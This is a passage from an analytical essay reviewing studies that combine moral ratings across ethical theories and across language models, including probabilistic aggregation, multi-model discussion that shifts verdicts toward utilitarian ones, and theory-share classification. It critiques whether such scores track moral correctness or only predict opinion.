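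A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the goals themselves, then counted how many babies the robot soothed or how many people the car rescued. These goals stay the same whichever theory the agent follows. The experiments therefore show that fused rewards mostly lead the agent to do what its designers consider good, but not whether a deontologist or a consequentialist would accept its choices. Agents that followed a single theory did behave differently. In the driving task, for example, the consequentialist agent stayed in its lane more and rescued fewer people than the others. The researchers could have used each of the five prompts to judge the combined agent's decisions. They do suggest that ordinary people and ethicists should rate such decisions in future studies.

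One reported failure shows that a spatial mistake can lead a machine to a verdict no theory endorses, even without any conflict between theories. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified that a baby was asleep to the right and that waking it went against its moral goals, but still went right because that led towards the milk, even though going up would have led there too. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better, so newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But no fusion rule can remove an error that appears in all the answers it combines.

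### Ratings from several language models

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines moral ratings across language models, not across ethical theories. Several models rated the behaviour in 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each case, the models rated acceptability from 0 to 1 under justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and common sense. Yuan and colleagues fused the ratings separately for each theory, so each case has five fused scores.

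The method assumes that behaviour is either acceptable or unacceptable on a given theory, and that the answer must be inferred from the models' ratings. Each model has one typical range of ratings for acceptable cases and a lower one for unacceptable cases. A program guesses these ranges, uses them to calculate how likely each case is to be acceptable, and then uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of the ranges. It repeats the last two steps until the figures settle. A model gets more weight if its two ranges are narrow and far apart. The weights therefore measure only how reliably each model detects a pattern that the models' own ratings produced.

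The estimated ranges are close together. GPT-4o-mini's ratings centre on 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while Llama2-13B's centre on 0.53 and 0.40. The scores below come from applying the published estimates for GPT-4o-mini, Llama2-13B, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to cases where all four models give the same rating.

| Rating from each of the four models | Average | Fused score |
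|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

The fused score is the probability that the hidden answer is "acceptable", so it can be close to 1 even when the behaviour is only just acceptable. All four models rated the behaviour that scored 0.99 as only slightly better than neutral. Neutral ratings give 0.70 because most of these models rarely rate anything highly, so a 0.5 from them is mildly favourable.

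The score is also high because the method treats the models' errors as independent. GPT-4o-mini's rating of 0.6 alone would make the case about 70 per cent likely to be acceptable. If the other three models had only learned the same patterns from similar texts, the fused score should be nearer 0.70 than 0.99.

The weighting does protect the result from random noise. Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that rated every case 0 or 1 at random, and measured each model's agreement with the fused result on a scale where 100 is perfect. When they took a simple mean, the fake model agreed with the result better than any real one did, scoring 81 on justice against 75 for GPT-4o-mini. With their own method, the fake model scored 56 and GPT-4o-mini 89. A random rater is easy to detect because its ratings don't match the others, but if all the models shared an error, their agreement would make them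 look reliable.

Yuan and colleagues also retrained models that disagreed with the consensus. By adjusting how Llama2-13B represented the word "deontology", they raised its agreement on that theory from 38 to 59. They suggest that this kind of improvement is a sign of coherent moral knowledge in the consensus. But a model can learn to imitate any consistent pattern, including a shared prejudice. When they used four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, retraining Llama2-7B slightly reduced its agreement. This supports the more modest conclusion that retraining can reveal whether there is a consistent pattern to learn.

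The score for deontology is closer to a forecast of how people would apply a rule-based standard than to what a deontologist would conclude, because the prompt told each model that it represented a wide range of people's thoughts and asked how likely the public was to see the behaviour as moral. Across all the cases, the five fused scores tended to rise and fall together. The weakest correlation, between deontology and utilitarianism, was about 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theories may agree about everyday disputes, or the models may be producing much the same general rating under five headings. Anyone who wanted one overall score would also have to decide whether to fuse across models or theories first, and the order could change the result, as it can with votes on premises and conclusions.

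### Models that discuss a case

Models can also exchange arguments before they give a rating. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had groups of two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds and try to reach a shared judgement. The models rated how acceptable it would be to break a moral norm for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model had also rated the dilemmas alone.

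After discussion, all six models tested became more willing to accept direct personal harm, such as pushing one person to his death to save five, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. On average, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. It did not significantly change ratings of impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

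These averages show that the groups weren't just averaging their members' views, because averaging the copies' separate ratings would have left the overall mean unchanged. They don't show whether any group reached a judgement outside the range of its members' own. Copies of one model can give different ratings on different occasions, so a group's final rating may match one that a member would have given alone. Comparing each group's final rating with its members' separate ratings would settle the question.

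Utilitarianism endorses the direction of the change, so the change isn't evidence of a verdict that no theory endorses. Keshmirian and colleagues worry instead that safety tests on single models could miss how the same models behave in groups. The reasons for the change are less certain than the change itself. They report in the text that groups became more impartial overall, but their results table shows a decrease in impartiality for five of the six models.

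Unlike the delegates in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, no member of these groups represented a theory. The final rating is the result of a conversation between copies of one model, and it has no weights that a user could inspect or question.

### A distribution instead of a verdict

A system can avoid a verdict that no ethical theory endorses by giving no verdict. *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each case by three shares that add up to 1, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. The shares show how well each theory explains the decision and reasoning described in a text. The proposed system also classifies cases under 15 narrower theories, such as rule utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

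They built a set of 450 cases, 30 for each narrower theory, from posts on online forums. Where they couldn't find enough examples, they used a language model to help produce more. An expert helped them infer which theory each case illustrated. They report a classification accuracy of 88.89 per cent, which measures how often the system's label matched the one in their data, not whether the people in the cases acted rightly.

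Each share measures how well a theory fits the reasoning someone gives, though a reader could mistake it for a credence. Suppose a man lies to his sister and defends the lie entirely by its good results. Consequentialism might get a share of 0.8 because it best fits his reasoning, but that doesn't make it 80 per cent likely to be true. A fused score that used the shares as weights would count each theory according to how well it fit the man's own defence of his lie.

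Making the shares add up to 1 also hides whether the theories agree. Each of the three might get a third if they all clearly condemn an act, if none has much bearing on it, or if they conflict. Aijaz and colleagues use entropy to study ethical pluralism, but an even spread could reflect any of these cases. A user would learn more from a list of what each theory implies about the act, with the shares beside it.

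A machine that has to act still needs a single choice. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that this could come from one theory, either one the user prefers or one the designer builds in. A theory would then endorse the verdict, and the user would know which one. But if the machine followed the theory with the largest share, it would judge each person by the theory that best fitted that person's own account of what they did.

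### Predicting opinion and being right

Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of their fused scores by comparing them with the judgements of people recruited online, on 400 cases. The scores matched those judgements in 56 per cent of cases for deontology and 61 per cent for utilitarianism, where a coin toss would match in about half. In the cases that people found clearest, the figures rose to 68 and 78 per cent. This suggests that the scores can predict some moral opinions, mainly about easy cases.

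Fused scores can predict one group's moral judgements but not another's. In a smaller study, Yuan and colleagues asked ten people from Asia and ten from Europe about several cases. In one, a woman who had left her fiancé expected him to keep looking after her cat while she worked abroad, and he didn't want to. The Asian group judged his behaviour immoral on both deontological and utilitarian grounds, while the European group judged it acceptable on both. The fused scores agreed with the Asian group, but nothing in the calculation could show which group was right.

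In another case, a man traded in a games console that he had given his nephews, because they were neglecting school to play on it. Both groups found this acceptable, but by the fused scores it was immoral on both theories. Yuan and colleagues say that disagreements like this can offer valuable alternative perspectives. That may be so, but a mismatch with human judgement should count against a score if a match counts in its favour. Yuan and colleagues say that they are aiming for coherence, and don't claim that the scores are morally correct. That is a fair description of a consensus among models, but a user who sees a probability of "moral acceptability" may well think it measures moral correctness.

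Baum and Slavkovik argue that collecting people's opinions does not spare designers from making moral judgements, though designers sometimes hope it will. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to represent them and which rule to use to combine them. The right answers depend on the machine's purpose. If a person thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block images of it, they think an average of many users' opinions would override a choice that should be hers. For a self-driving car or a system that decides which patients to treat first, many other people have a claim to be heard.

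Public opinion can be evidence about what is right, especially if people have thought carefully and aren't all making the same mistake. But in a society where most people approved of slavery, a system that perfectly predicted majority opinion would have given slavery a high score, and adding more opinions from that society would only have raised the system's confidence.

A company that wants to know how many users a photograph will upset needs only a prediction, not the true moral theory. The pharmacist needs more than a prediction. If a machine scores splitting the doses at 74 because 74 per cent of people would approve, she learns roughly what reaction to expect. Before she treats the score as a reason to split them, she needs some reason to think those people are right about promises and rescues, and they may have been as unsure as she is.
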